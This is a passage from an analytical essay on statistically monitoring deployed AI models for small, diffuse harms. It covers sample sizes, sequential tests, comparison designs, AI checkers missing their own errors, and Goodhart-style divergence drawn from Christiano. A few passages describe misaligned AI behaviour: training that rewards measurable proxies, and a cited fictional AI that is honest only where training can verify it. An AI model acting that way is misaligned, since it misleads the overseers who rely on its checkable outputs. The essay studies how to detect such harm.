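The formula assumes that events are independent, but retractions are not. If journals retracted papers in batches of ten, 1,650 retractions would reflect only 165 separate decisions. The study would then need ten times as many papers, or 14 million in each group. Together, the two groups would equal almost eight years of the world's output at that average rate.

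The same thing happens when many records come from one firm. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, set out the standard correction, which multiplies the sample by

1 + (n − 1) × ρ

where n is the number of items per firm and ρ is the share of the total variation that lies between firms. With 1,000 payslips per firm, a ρ of only 0.002 triples the sample.

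For event rates they give a different formula, based on how much the true rate varies between firms. Suppose the standard deviation of that rate across firms is a quarter of the average, and each firm normally corrects ten payslips a year. Detecting a 20% rise with a year of data then takes about 74 firms in each group. If each firm made 1,000 corrections a year, it would still take about 31, and more data from the same firms would not lower that number. The corresponding minimum is about 109 firms per group for a 10% rise and 2,500 for a 2% rise. Comparing each firm with its own past lowers these numbers, because much of the variation between firms is permanent.

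Changes in reporting limit how small a rise in errors can be detected, however much data is collected. Suppose the share of errors that people record tends to differ between the two groups by about 2%, for reasons unrelated to AI. Detecting a 10% rise then takes roughly 2,500 baseline events instead of 1,650. If the share tends to differ by 4%, no number of events is enough, because the reporting difference alone could too easily look like a 10% rise. In general, a rise must be at least 2.8 times as large as the typical difference in reporting to be detectable. To detect a 2% decline in quality, an analyst would have to know that reporting had stayed constant to within about 0.7%, and it is hard to think of any record in this field that meets that standard.

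### Looking every week

A surveillance team will test its data whenever new records arrive rather than once at the end of a year, and each test is another chance of a false alarm. If the team tests the accumulated data at the usual 5% level on ten evenly spaced occasions, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

Sequential tests solve this with a stricter threshold that allows for all the looks in advance. The US Vaccine Safety Datalink, which monitors vaccines using health records, borrowed the idea from industry, where engineers used such tests to monitor production (*Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*). Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, describe the version that vaccine researchers now use most, the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. At each look, the analyst compares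 the count so far, c, with the expected count, μ. If c is larger, the analyst calculates

LLR = (μ − c) + c × ln(c ÷ μ)

The log-likelihood ratio (LLR) is the logarithm of the ratio of the count's probability under the increase in risk that fits it best to its probability under no increase. The alarm sounds when the LLR reaches a threshold that depends on how long the surveillance will last.

Suppose the team plans to stop when the expected count reaches 50 events, and requires at least three observed events before any alarm. The threshold is then 3.54. When the expected count is 20, 33 observed events give an LLR of 3.53, just short of an alarm, and 34 give 4.04. A single test planned for that moment would have needed only 29 events. The sequential test needs five more because the team could also check for an alarm at every earlier moment.

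Kulldorff and Silva calculated how well the test performs when the overall chance of a false alarm is 5%. "Wait" in the table is the number of events the team would normally have expected by the time of the alarm, averaged over the cases where an alarm occurs.

| Events expected by the end of surveillance | Chance of detecting a 50% rise | Wait | Chance of detecting a doubling | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
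| 10 | 32% | 4.3 | 73% | 4.1 |
| 20 | 49% | 8.7 | 94% | 6.6 |
| 50 | 83% | 19.8 | Almost 100% | 8.5 |
| 100 | 98% | 28.5 | Almost 100% | 8.9 |

Longer surveillance misses fewer real problems and has little downside, because a large increase still sets off the alarm early. Requiring three events before an alarm also helps. Without this rule, one event in the first few days can raise an alarm, and the team has to set a higher threshold for the rest of the period to compensate.

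The changes that matter most for diffuse harm are much smaller than any in the table, but the formula can be extended to them. If a system normally receives 1,000 records a year, a 50% rise would set off the alarm after about 12 days on average. A 20% rise would take roughly 12 weeks, a 10% rise 11 months, and a 2% rise more than 20 years. These figures assume the team knows the expected count exactly.

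MaxSPRT suits a new release because it counts from the first day. It is less suited to a model that works well for ten months and then gets worse, because the ten good months dilute the later excess. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, handles that case better. Suppose 20 records normally arrive each week and the team wants to catch a rise to 24. Each week the chart adds the new count to a running score, subtracts 22, and resets the score to zero if it is negative. Counts of 25, 20 and 27 would take the score from zero to 3, then 1, then 6. While the rate is normal, the score keeps falling back to zero, so earlier good weeks do not offset a later rise. After a rise to 24, the score climbs by about two a week.

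A lower alarm threshold detects the rise sooner but causes more false alarms. With the threshold at a score of 15, the chart would detect the rise in seven or eight weeks on average and give a false alarm about once in two years. At 30, false alarms would be decades apart, but detecting the rise would take about 15 weeks.

A system that followed 25 models on 40 kinds of task would need 1,000 charts. At the lower setting, each chart would give one false alarm in two years, so the system would produce about ten every week. At the higher setting it would produce roughly two a month, which a small team could investigate. Vaccine researchers have struggled to investigate alarms even though they watch far fewer combinations. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, a review of 18 studies that used rapid monitoring, found that two-thirds did not go on to report a more rigorous evaluation of the signals.

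### From use to alarm

Detection delay has three parts. The first is the time from use to failure, such as the wait for a public holiday in the payroll example. The second is the time until that failure is recorded, during which an employee notices the shortfall, complains and gets a corrected payslip. The third is the statistical delay, from the first records to the alarm.

Better statistics can shorten only the last part of the delay, which is sometimes the smallest. Retractions come a median of about two years after publication, reports of self-driving incidents come an average of 170 days after the incident, and the latest large study of how long AI-written code lasts covers code that is at least 15 months old.

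Late records also interfere with sequential tests. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that most such tests assume the data used in earlier analyses will not change. That assumption fails if a firm adds corrections to last month's file or an insurer revises a diagnosis. Waiting until each month's records have settled would avoid the problem but lengthen the delay. Leite (2018), in a thesis on whether Britain could run such a system for vaccines, names data delays as a possible obstacle.

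Detection also takes longer when people take up a product slowly. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2021) tested monitoring on past vaccination data. Monitoring became sensitive enough within one or two months for seasonal flu vaccines, which many people get at once, but took up to nine months for vaccines with slower uptake. Detection time also depends on the type of harm. In the simulation in *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*, the system usually flagged an excess of fever-related seizures after two months. It usually took six months to flag an excess of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a much rarer nerve disorder, and in 10% of the runs it never did.

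A popular AI model is more like a flu vaccine, since millions of people may start using it in the same week, but they may also stop soon afterwards. Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At 20 records a week, seven weeks would yield 140 records, or 35 per model if use were evenly divided. That is about enough to detect that one model makes 50% more errors, but far too few to detect a 20% increase. Error rates can also vary with a model's settings. On one test of reading documents, the newest of the four scored 33.4% at its "high" effort setting and 28.0% at the setting above it, so records that gave only the model's name could mix two error rates.

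Customers often stay with an older model for months, so analysts have more time than the gap between releases. A finding about a model may be useful even after the developer has replaced it, because the contracts and payroll code that the model produced will still be in use.

### What to compare with

The calculations so far cover only random error. A comparison of millions of events can still be wrong if the two groups differ in some other way.

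Comparing the same population before and after a change is the easiest design, but also the most easily skewed by other changes over the same period. The Vaccine Safety Datalink tested its methods on the older whole-cell whooping cough vaccine, which the team expected to cause more seizures than the newer kind, but the data appeared to show the opposite. Recorded seizures had been rising for years, most likely because the participating sites were getting better at collecting data, and this made the newer vaccine look worse. An AI model released while firms are improving their error logs would also look worse than it is.

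Li and colleagues measured how often comparisons with historical rates raise false alarms. They chose 93 health problems that vaccines could not plausibly cause and compared their rates after vaccination with historical rates in four large US databases. A sound method would have flagged about 5% of these problems. The simplest comparison flagged between 30% and 100%, depending on the vaccine and the database. Adjusting for age and sex helped in some cases, but 12 of 13 analyses still flagged at least 40%. The team also simulated harms by adding extra cases. The method rarely missed these, but the smallest was a 50% increase.

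Comparing firms that adopt an AI tool with similar firms over the same months removes trends that affect both groups. Suppose payroll firms that adopt the tool go from 10 corrections per 10,000 payslips to 13, while similar firms that have not adopted it go from 10 to 11. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, or 2 extra corrections per 10,000 payslips. In a staggered design, firms adopt at different times, and those that have not yet adopted can serve as a comparison for those that have, so a single odd month cannot explain the result.

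*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with 1,380 that had not adopted it but had looked similar over the preceding six months. The researchers dated each adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor configuration file. After adoption, warnings from automatic code scans rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%. The volume of new code also jumped at first, to between three and five times its previous level, which may account for some of the extra warnings. But complexity rose even after the researchers allowed for the pace of development.

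The design assumes that adopters and non-adopters would have followed parallel paths without the tool, which nobody can fully test. A project might adopt Cursor just as it begins an ambitious rewrite, and the rewrite would then look like an effect of Cursor. Another complication is that some projects were already using AI in their code editors, so for them adopting an agent means moving from one kind of AI to another. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) separates these projects from those with no trace of it.

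Staggered comparisons also need many groups. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance (2026)* reports a simulation of software teams in which detecting a change of about four points in stability took about 50 teams under ideal conditions, and telling whether the change depended on how capable a team was took several hundred. Simple before-and-after comparisons overstated the effects.

Inside one organisation, an analyst can match work more closely, for example by comparing two modules that the same payroll firm maintained in the same month. At the company that told its engineers to double their output, the developers who adopted AI already differed from the others, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output after adoption with the same developer's output before it. They also show that aligning the data on the day of the company's order makes a sudden increase look gradual, because the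 order applied to everyone at once but developers started using AI at different times afterwards. Aligning error records on a model's release date would cause the same problem if customers switched gradually.

Finally, an analyst can track outcomes that the AI should not affect. AI-written holiday-pay code cannot cause an employee to give the wrong home address. If address corrections rise by 10% in the same months that pay corrections rise by 15%, people are probably reporting more errors in general, which leaves an increase of about 4.5% in pay corrections to explain. Li and colleagues used their 93 unrelated health problems this way to measure the method's typical error and adjust the other results for it. False alarms fell to about the intended rate, but the method then missed more of the real harms. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* combines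 the same correction with MaxSPRT. Outcomes that AI does not affect will be hard to find, since a firm that uses AI for payroll may soon use it for address changes too.

### When nobody works without AI

Most of these designs need some people who are not using the tool. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised experiment in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI and others without. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR began a second experiment that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. As before, the developers described each task in advance, and METR then randomly assigned whether they could use AI for it.

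METR (2026) said in February that it considers the new results unreliable because developers were avoiding work without AI. More of them were declining to take part because they did not want to do half their work that way. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted to avoiding any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another did not complete any of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

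The ten developers who returned from the first study were an estimated 18% faster with AI, and the 47 new ones were an estimated 4% faster, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gains are probably larger, because the people and tasks missing from the study are the ones that AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which contributed to the refusals. It believes that rising expectations of AI mattered more, but the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

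METR was measuring speed, but a study of errors would face the same refusals. If developers keep back the tasks they trust AI to do well, AI will probably look more error-prone than it is. If they keep back more of these tasks each year, AI will appear to be getting worse.

All of METR's alternatives have problems. Higher pay and shorter, more intensive experiments might keep people in the study. Setting the tasks would stop developers from choosing them, but the work would be less like their usual work. Assigning each person to work entirely with or without AI would reduce selective choice of tasks, but more people would refuse, and the study would be less able to detect an effect. METR also plans to use surveys, but developers in its first experiment believed AI was making them about 20% faster when it was slowing them down.

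The shrinking comparison group is also a problem for observational studies. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development? (2026)* cites an estimate that about 29% of GitHub repositories had adopted coding agents by February 2026. The usable comparison group is smaller than the remaining 71% or so, because many repositories are inactive and some of the others will contain AI work that left no trace. In biomedical papers, the unexposed share may already be close to 10%. When only 10% of the work is free of AI, a comparison needs about 2.8 times as many items in total as one with an even split. At 1%, it needs about 25 times as many. The people who still avoid AI by then may also differ from AI users in other ways, and a larger sample would not correct for those differences.

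### Reserved groups and random rollouts

One response is to set aside a group that agrees to keep working without AI. If firms correct one payslip in 1,000, detecting a 10% difference in that rate would require 1.65 million payslips from AI-free software, which is a year of monthly pay for about 137,000 people. These firms would give up whatever AI saves them and have to keep staff who can still do the work. METR's experience suggests that many would drop out or quietly use AI anyway. Such a group makes most sense where organisations already have reasons to preserve the skill. A hospital, for example, might want radiologists who can read scans without AI in case the system fails.

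But an AI-free group is needed only to find out whether AI does worse than people. A new version can be compared with the old one by studying people who still use the old one, who are much easier to recruit. A provider could switch a random half of its business customers to the new version and the rest some months later. The two halves should then differ only by chance, and publicity about AI errors should affect both equally. Because employees share work, the provider would have to assign whole firms, and the minimum numbers of firms given earlier would apply.

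Software companies already do something similar on a small scale. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly recommends releasing AI-assisted code to 1% of users first and reversing the release quickly if something breaks. This works well for crashes, but in a system that receives 20 records a week, 1% of users would supply one record every five weeks, too few to reveal a small rise in errors.

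An even split is much faster, but detecting a 20% rise would still take 43 weeks, because each half needs 430 records and would normally supply ten a week. Raising the share of errors that people record from one in 100 to one in ten would cut that to just over four weeks. A provider could do this by paying for full checks on a random sample of work from both halves, which may well be cheaper than running two versions for most of a year.

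Delaying a new version for half of the customers has drawbacks too. If the version is better, those customers wait for the improvement, which may include security fixes. If it is worse, the other half get the extra errors while the count builds up. The provider also has to keep the old model running, and it still needs its customers' records of corrected payslips.

New models arrive every few weeks, so a provider would rarely finish one such comparison before the next release. It could instead keep a random tenth of its customers on one fixed version for a year and compare every new release with that version. This would also reveal a series of declines that are each too small to notice alone. Those customers would have an increasingly outdated model, and the provider would probably have to offer them a discount to stay.

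## Harms that would not show in the totals

Even a provider that ran such comparisons for years would be comparing only recorded errors. One objection to the whole approach is that surveillance counts only errors that someone eventually recognises, so it misses the ones nobody recognises. Those are the errors that most need surveillance, because people can deal with the others as they find them.

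### Does anyone have to recognise the error?

Surveillance can count the effects of errors that nobody has recognised, as long as some recorded consequence becomes more common when the AI gets worse. Nobody has to know what caused each case. A pathologist can diagnose an interval cancer without knowing whether the AI that helped read the mammogram was at fault. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues estimated the number of invented references without knowing which references were invented.

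Recognising an error also depends on who looks and when. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had an AI model read 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and it judged that something had gone wrong in 63% of them. In 79% of those failures, the user gave no sign of a problem, and only 12% were clearly visible. A monitor that relied on complaints would have missed most of the failures, but a model better at spotting errors found them in the transcripts two years later.

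The 79% is a rough figure. Most of the users sent only one message, so they never responded to the answer, and in longer conversations the share was 50%. Potts and Sudhof tested the labels by having two AI models apply them, and the two agreed in 94% of cases. But both models had the same notes on each conversation, and agreement fell to 86% when they had only the conversations. Two models can also agree on a wrong label.

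*A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) reports that 85.6% of failures were invisible among the people least practised with AI, compared with 22.1% among the most practised. The most practised users had more failures overall because they had more visible ones, so a count of complaints would make their AI look worse.

The objection therefore applies only to errors that leave no distinctive trace and that no later or better reader will find. Six situations can produce such errors or hide them for a long time.

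### When the truth never comes out

Suppose a finance ministry asks an AI system whether to delay a tax rise by a year. The system recommends the delay, the ministry agrees, and the economy grows by 1.5%. Nobody will know how much it would have grown without the delay, so no record can show that the advice was bad.

Statistics can get around this if there are enough similar decisions. If 10,000 shops asked whether to raise their prices, and a random half got their advice from a new model, an analyst could compare the profits of the two halves, even though no shop would know whether its own advice had been good. But governments make few decisions that are similar enough to compare in this way.

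An analyst could also score any forecasts in the advice, such as a prediction of next year's growth. Accurate forecasts would be somewhat reassuring, but they would not show that the recommendation was right, because that depends on what the other choice would have led to and what the ministry wanted.

### When every system makes the same mistake

If a court changes how a common contract clause works and every model keeps applying the old rule, law firms will make the same error whichever model they use, so a comparison between models will show no difference.

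Models tend to make the same mistakes. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, though with only three wrong answers available, some of this agreement would happen by chance. A majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models tend to agree more often when both are wrong, so the problem may grow as models improve.

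However, only five of the 305 questions were missed by all 15 models, and Manrique and colleagues attribute three of these shared errors to ambiguity, a contested doctrine or a document that the models had not seen.

The same problem affects predictions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. The comparison is loose because the people answered different questions, and an event that surprises everyone makes all the forecasts wrong in the same direction.

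Comparing AI work with human work could still expose a shared error, but work done without AI is becoming scarce.

### When AI keeps the records or does the checking

Suppose an AI tool writes up a medical consultation and leaves out the patient's remark about feeling dizzy since starting a new pill. A second tool then assigns diagnosis codes from those notes. The hospital's records will show no dizziness, and a regulator that searches them for side effects will count one case too few.

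An AI checker can miss the same things as the AI that did the work. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested six models on questions about medical images, then had each model check its own answers in a fresh session. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers. All six were also more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high. When a model answered the question again without seeing its first answer, it made the same or a compatible mistake 79% of the time.

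These were small models, and stronger ones probably do better. But *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found a similar weakness in ten models that carry out computer tasks. The models almost always checked their work, but many errors remained, and they repaired only about half of the errors they detected. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) suggests one reason, that checking some kinds of answer takes essentially the same knowledge as producing them.

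A model's confidence is not much help either. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on users' own devices. Its stated confidence averaged about 99% and was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Asking the same question five times and comparing the answers worked better, but cannot catch a mistake the model makes every time.

An update that makes a model worse can also make its checker more lenient. The number of recorded errors may then stay the same, just as it can when people report a smaller share of the errors they see.

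### When output grows faster than checking

ChatGPT handled 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2.6 billion a day in June 2025, according to figures that Potts and Sudhof cite. Human checking rarely grows that fast. If a company's use of AI contract summaries grows sixfold while its lawyers keep checking 1,000 a month, the share they check falls to a sixth of what it was.

| | Before | After |
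|---|---|---|
| Summaries delivered | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| Summaries checked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True error rate | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Errors found | 10 | 15 |
| Errors found per 10,000 delivered | 10 | 2.5 |
| Errors found per 1,000 checked | 10 | 15 |

A manager who divides the errors found by the number of summaries delivered will think the error rate has fallen to a quarter of what it was, when it has risen by half. Dividing by the number of summaries checked solves the problem, as long as the lawyers check a random sample and record its size.

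Often nobody records how many outputs people have checked. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. About 45% came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. Three retractions among the roughly 400 papers without Lean code would be an excellent record if mathematicians had read them all closely, but the number of retractions does not show how many they have read.

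### When people improve the measure instead of the work

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an early account of how measured and unmeasured quality could diverge. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice, but it cannot help Bob work out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants. Christiano argues that machine learning will make trial and error much more powerful, so society will get better at reaching measurable goals and may lose sight of what the measures stood for. For example, police could reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by suppressing complaints.

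A surveillance system's indicators can also become targets. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, an essay that builds on Christiano's, gives the hypothetical example of an executive who rewards programmers for reducing the error messages on a dashboard. The programmers respond by making the software fail silently. Similarly, if customers judged a payroll company by its rate of corrected payslips, the company could make corrections harder to request.

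Christiano expects people to spot such problems and improve the measures for a while. He fears that this job will eventually become too complex for people, who will hand it to systems that also pursue something measurable. There may then be no single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

In the comments on Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman doubted that such a halfway state would last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage, while people who could no longer do this would soon lose almost all control. But people can't undo damage until they know it exists, and they may not notice diffuse harm. Christiano was describing how things might fail, and thought it more likely that people would avoid catastrophe.

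Experiments show the same divergence on a small scale. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that this training raised error rates on four tests by 5 to 9 percentage points, or about 60% in relative terms. A company that measured only how pleasant its chatbot seemed could have mistaken the change for an improvement.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.8 million texts that people had judged through votes, prizes and editorial decisions. In code, mathematics, journalism and law, criteria that people could put into words accounted for at least 85% of the preferences that a model could learn from the texts. In humour, creative writing and peer review, they accounted for 61% to 85%. The more the researchers emphasised the stated criteria, the more their models lost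 of the preferences those criteria did not cover. These are judgments of taste and merit, so the result may not fully apply to factual accuracy.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes much of today's misaligned behaviour to a related problem, how training grades tasks that are hard to check.

### When the harm arrives all at once

Suppose several thousand firms run payroll code from the same model, and all of it miscalculates monthly pay when February has 29 days. The firms could use the code for three years without having to correct a single payment because of this error. On the next leap day, they would all underpay their staff, and the surveillance system would report the problem at the same time as the employees did.

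Christiano describes a much worse case, in which automated systems across society fail together during a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack, and people cannot recover. He also points out that a society good at fixing small failures might never get a medium-sized one as a warning.

Outcome counts cannot predict a first failure, but exposure records would show how many firms depend on code from the same model, and therefore how many might fail together. A regulator could use those records to decide where to test unusual dates and conditions.

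### Stronger tools and old errors

Some errors that nobody can spot today will be easy to spot later. About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry and runs to about 15,000 pages. They announced the proof in 1983, but it had a gap that took nine years and more than 1,000 pages to fix, according to Plus, a mathematics magazine.

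More errors remained. In October 2026, Axiom Math released a complete Lean version of the proof. Dozens of AI agents had written it in 24 days, directed by Axiom's staff. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that most of the problems they found in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 were more noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Huxiu, a Chinese news site, dates the faulty argument to 1986, so it had stood for about 40 years.

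The theorem is true, as Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes how Axiom's proof reaches it by another route. The mistake did no lasting damage to the classification, but it shows that specialists can miss an error for decades and that a new tool can then find it within weeks.

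Everyday work could also be rechecked later if people keep it. A company that stores its contracts alongside the AI summaries could have a better model reread them in 2030 and count the errors each 2026 model version made. Potts and Sudhof used much the same method to study old conversations. They acknowledge that their checking model was far stronger than the models it checked, and that people monitoring the newest models have no such advantage. A later check also cannot help anyone who has already signed a bad contract.

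Even a perfect checker needs a correct statement of what to check. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that looks right but allows the numbers to be zero. The statement is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of it but would still accept it as a well-formed statement, so a person has to notice that it is the wrong theorem. A contract summary can be checked against the contract, but there is nothing comparable for checking the ministry's tax advice.

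### Examining a random sample in depth

An organisation can have experts examine a random sample of items as thoroughly as possible, without waiting for better tools or for errors to surface. If a share p of all items contain an error, the chance that 300 random items contain none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so a sample of 300 with no errors puts the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. For a sample of n items with no errors, the upper limit at the same confidence is roughly 3 ÷ n.

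This assumes that the examiners catch every error. If they catch only a share s, the limit becomes

3 ÷ (n × s)

Experts in the *EduPanel* study caught 44% of planted errors. At that rate, finding no errors in a sample of 300 would only put the error rate below about 2.3%. If examiners cannot recognise a type of error, their detection rate for it is zero, and even a very large sample sets no upper limit on how often it occurs.

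Audits are also better at ruling out a high error rate than at detecting a small increase. Checking 300 financial briefs at 27 minutes each would take 135 hours. Reliably distinguishing an error rate of 1.2% from 1.0% would require checking about 43,000 briefs from each model version, or more than 19,000 hours per version.

Planting known errors in the sample is one way to estimate s. Another is capture–recapture, which ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one examiner finds 40 errors and another, working separately, finds 30, including 20 that the first also found. The second examiner found half of the first one's errors, so 30 is probably about half of the total, which would be 60. Together they found 50, so about ten remain. Spangher and colleagues used a related method to estimate how much their models would gain from criteria they had not yet discovered.

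The estimate will be too low if the sample contains errors that neither examiner can recognise. If there were 100 such errors in addition to the others, the examiners' counts would not change and the estimate would still be 60. Two copies of one AI model would therefore be a poor choice of examiners, and two different models might not be much better. Planted errors have the same weakness, since people can plant only the kinds of errors they know about.

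### From the parts people can check to the rest

Many pieces of work combine parts that anyone can check, such as a policy paper's references and sums, with parts that no one can, such as its recommendation. If careless work tends to be careless throughout, errors in the references are a reason to doubt the recommendation.

Some evidence supports this. In the study of Colombian law, models that did better on multiple-choice questions also did better on written answers, with a rank correlation of 0.94 across the 15 models. But the best multiple-choice score was 0.905, while no model scored above 0.451 for the correctness of its written answers. The written score measures how closely an answer matches an expert's, so 0.451 does not mean that the best model was wrong more than half the time. Still, the multiple-choice test, which is easy to check, ranked the models well but was a poor guide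 to how reliable each one was.

Models whose written answers stuck more closely to the question tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.46), so how helpful an answer sounded was no guide to whether it was correct.

This evidence compares one model with another, but an auditor would need to know whether errors in one part of a document predict errors in the rest of it. Even if they do, the auditor learns more from finding an error than from finding none. Suppose that 10% of policy papers are unreliable, and that an invented reference appears in 30% of those and in 1% of the others. A paper with an invented reference then has a 77% chance of being unreliable, while a paper without one still has a 7% chance, only slightly below the original 10%.

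The link can also disappear if developers train a model until it never invents a reference, because clean references will then no longer be evidence about the recommendation. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* quotes a fictional scenario in which an AI system is honest only about things its training can verify. A model like that would do well on every checkable part and could still mislead people about the rest. Auditors would have to test the link again for each new model by fully examining some papers, including their recommendations where experts can judge them.

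Sometimes a check does not cover a paper's main result. According to Xena, of the roughly 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed could easily assume it covered the main result.

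### What silence is worth

The more likely a surveillance system is to raise an alarm when something has gone wrong, the more reassuring it is when there is no alarm. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that an update made a model worse, and the system has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm if it did not.

| Chance that the system would flag the decline | Chance of a decline, given no alarm |
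|---|---|
| 80% | 5% |
| 30% | 16% |
| 5% | 20% |

In the bottom row, the decline does not show up in the records, so an alarm could only go off by chance. The analyst therefore learns nothing from the absence of an alarm, even if the system covers millions of uses.

Some harms will stay in that bottom row even with good records and regular audits. They include bad advice on one-off decisions, mistakes that people and all their tools share, and faults whose triggering conditions have not yet occurred. They also include harms that nobody has thought to measure. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, as *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* recounts, but its damage to people took decades to become clear. A system that counted engine faults would not have detected that damage.

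For other harms, the operator can estimate the detection rate by adding artificial errors to a copy of the records and seeing how often the system detects them. The operator could then report, for example, that corrected payslips had shown no signal and that the system had an 80% chance of detecting a 20% rise in them. That would be useful evidence about payroll errors that employees notice, but not about those they never notice or about the ministry's tax advice.

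## Whether statistical findings lead to political action

Suppose a surveillance system shows that a model update raised the rate of payroll errors by a fifth, and investigators confirm the cause. Employees will keep losing money until the developer fixes the model or someone with authority forces the developer to fix it. In the rofecoxib case, most of the delay came after the evidence was available, and Congress did not order an active monitoring system until 2007.

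### Why a rate is hard to act on

One difficulty, which the economist Thomas Schelling described in *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968), is that people will send money for a particular child who needs an operation, but few are upset to hear that poorer hospitals will let slightly more patients die. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic tested the idea in *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007) by giving people $5 and asking them to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about a seven-year-old girl called Rokia gave an average of $2.38, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. When the appeal contained both, the average was $1.43, so the statistics seemed to weaken the effect of the girl's story.

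The effect may be much smaller than that. Lee and Feeley (2016) pooled the experiments and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and people's willingness to help. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the Rokia experiment with a larger sample and found no effect. Small gifts to charity are also a poor model of how a legislature makes decisions, so this research cannot explain much on its own.

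Political scientists have looked more directly at what gets a government's attention. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events" such as earthquakes and oil spills. These are sudden and fairly rare, they harm an identifiable place or group (or suggest that worse is coming), and officials learn of them at about the same time as the public. A gradual rise in payroll errors has none of these features. Birkland also found that an event is not enough by itself. Earthquakes led to more new policy than hurricanes did, partly because an organised community of scientists and engineers had proposals ready.

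The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups often fail to defend an interest they share. Suppose payroll errors cost 10 million employees $4 a year each, and fixing them would cost the developer $20 million. The fix would save the employees $40 million a year. But nobody will give up an afternoon for $4, and each employee would benefit from a successful campaign without having joined it. The developer could sensibly spend millions on lawyers and lobbyists to avoid the fix.

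James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), called this combination of scattered benefits and concentrated costs "entrepreneurial politics". Such laws do pass, usually because a politician or campaigner takes up the cause and uses a scandal or crisis to arouse the public. If Birkland and Wilson are right, a good statistical finding will tend to go unused until an event draws attention to the problem and someone pushes for action.

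### Thalidomide

Thalidomide was a sedative that the West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling in the mid-1950s. Some doctors recommended it for morning sickness. Clusters of babies were then born with phocomelia, a very rare condition in which the hands or feet grow almost directly from the trunk.

Widukind Lenz, a German paediatrician, sent questionnaires to the parents of children with phocomelia and to their doctors. About 20% of the mothers initially reported taking thalidomide, but half did when Lenz asked about the drug specifically, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The general question had therefore missed more than half of the mothers known to have taken it. Lenz warned the company on November 15, 1961, and spoke at a medical meeting five days later. William McBride, an obstetrician in Australia, had independently reached the same conclusion.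 Phocomelia was normally so rare that neither man needed a subtle comparison to reach it. The drug left the German market almost immediately, but it had already injured some 10,000 children worldwide.

The United States had never approved thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had found the evidence in the application weak and asked for proof that the drug was safe in pregnancy. But the company applying to sell it had already sent over 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,200 doctors for what the law then treated as trials, and the doctors had given them to as many as 20,000 patients. In the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, agency historian John Swann puts the number of affected American newborns at about 17. Around ten cases came from the trials and the rest from pills that parents had brought from abroad.

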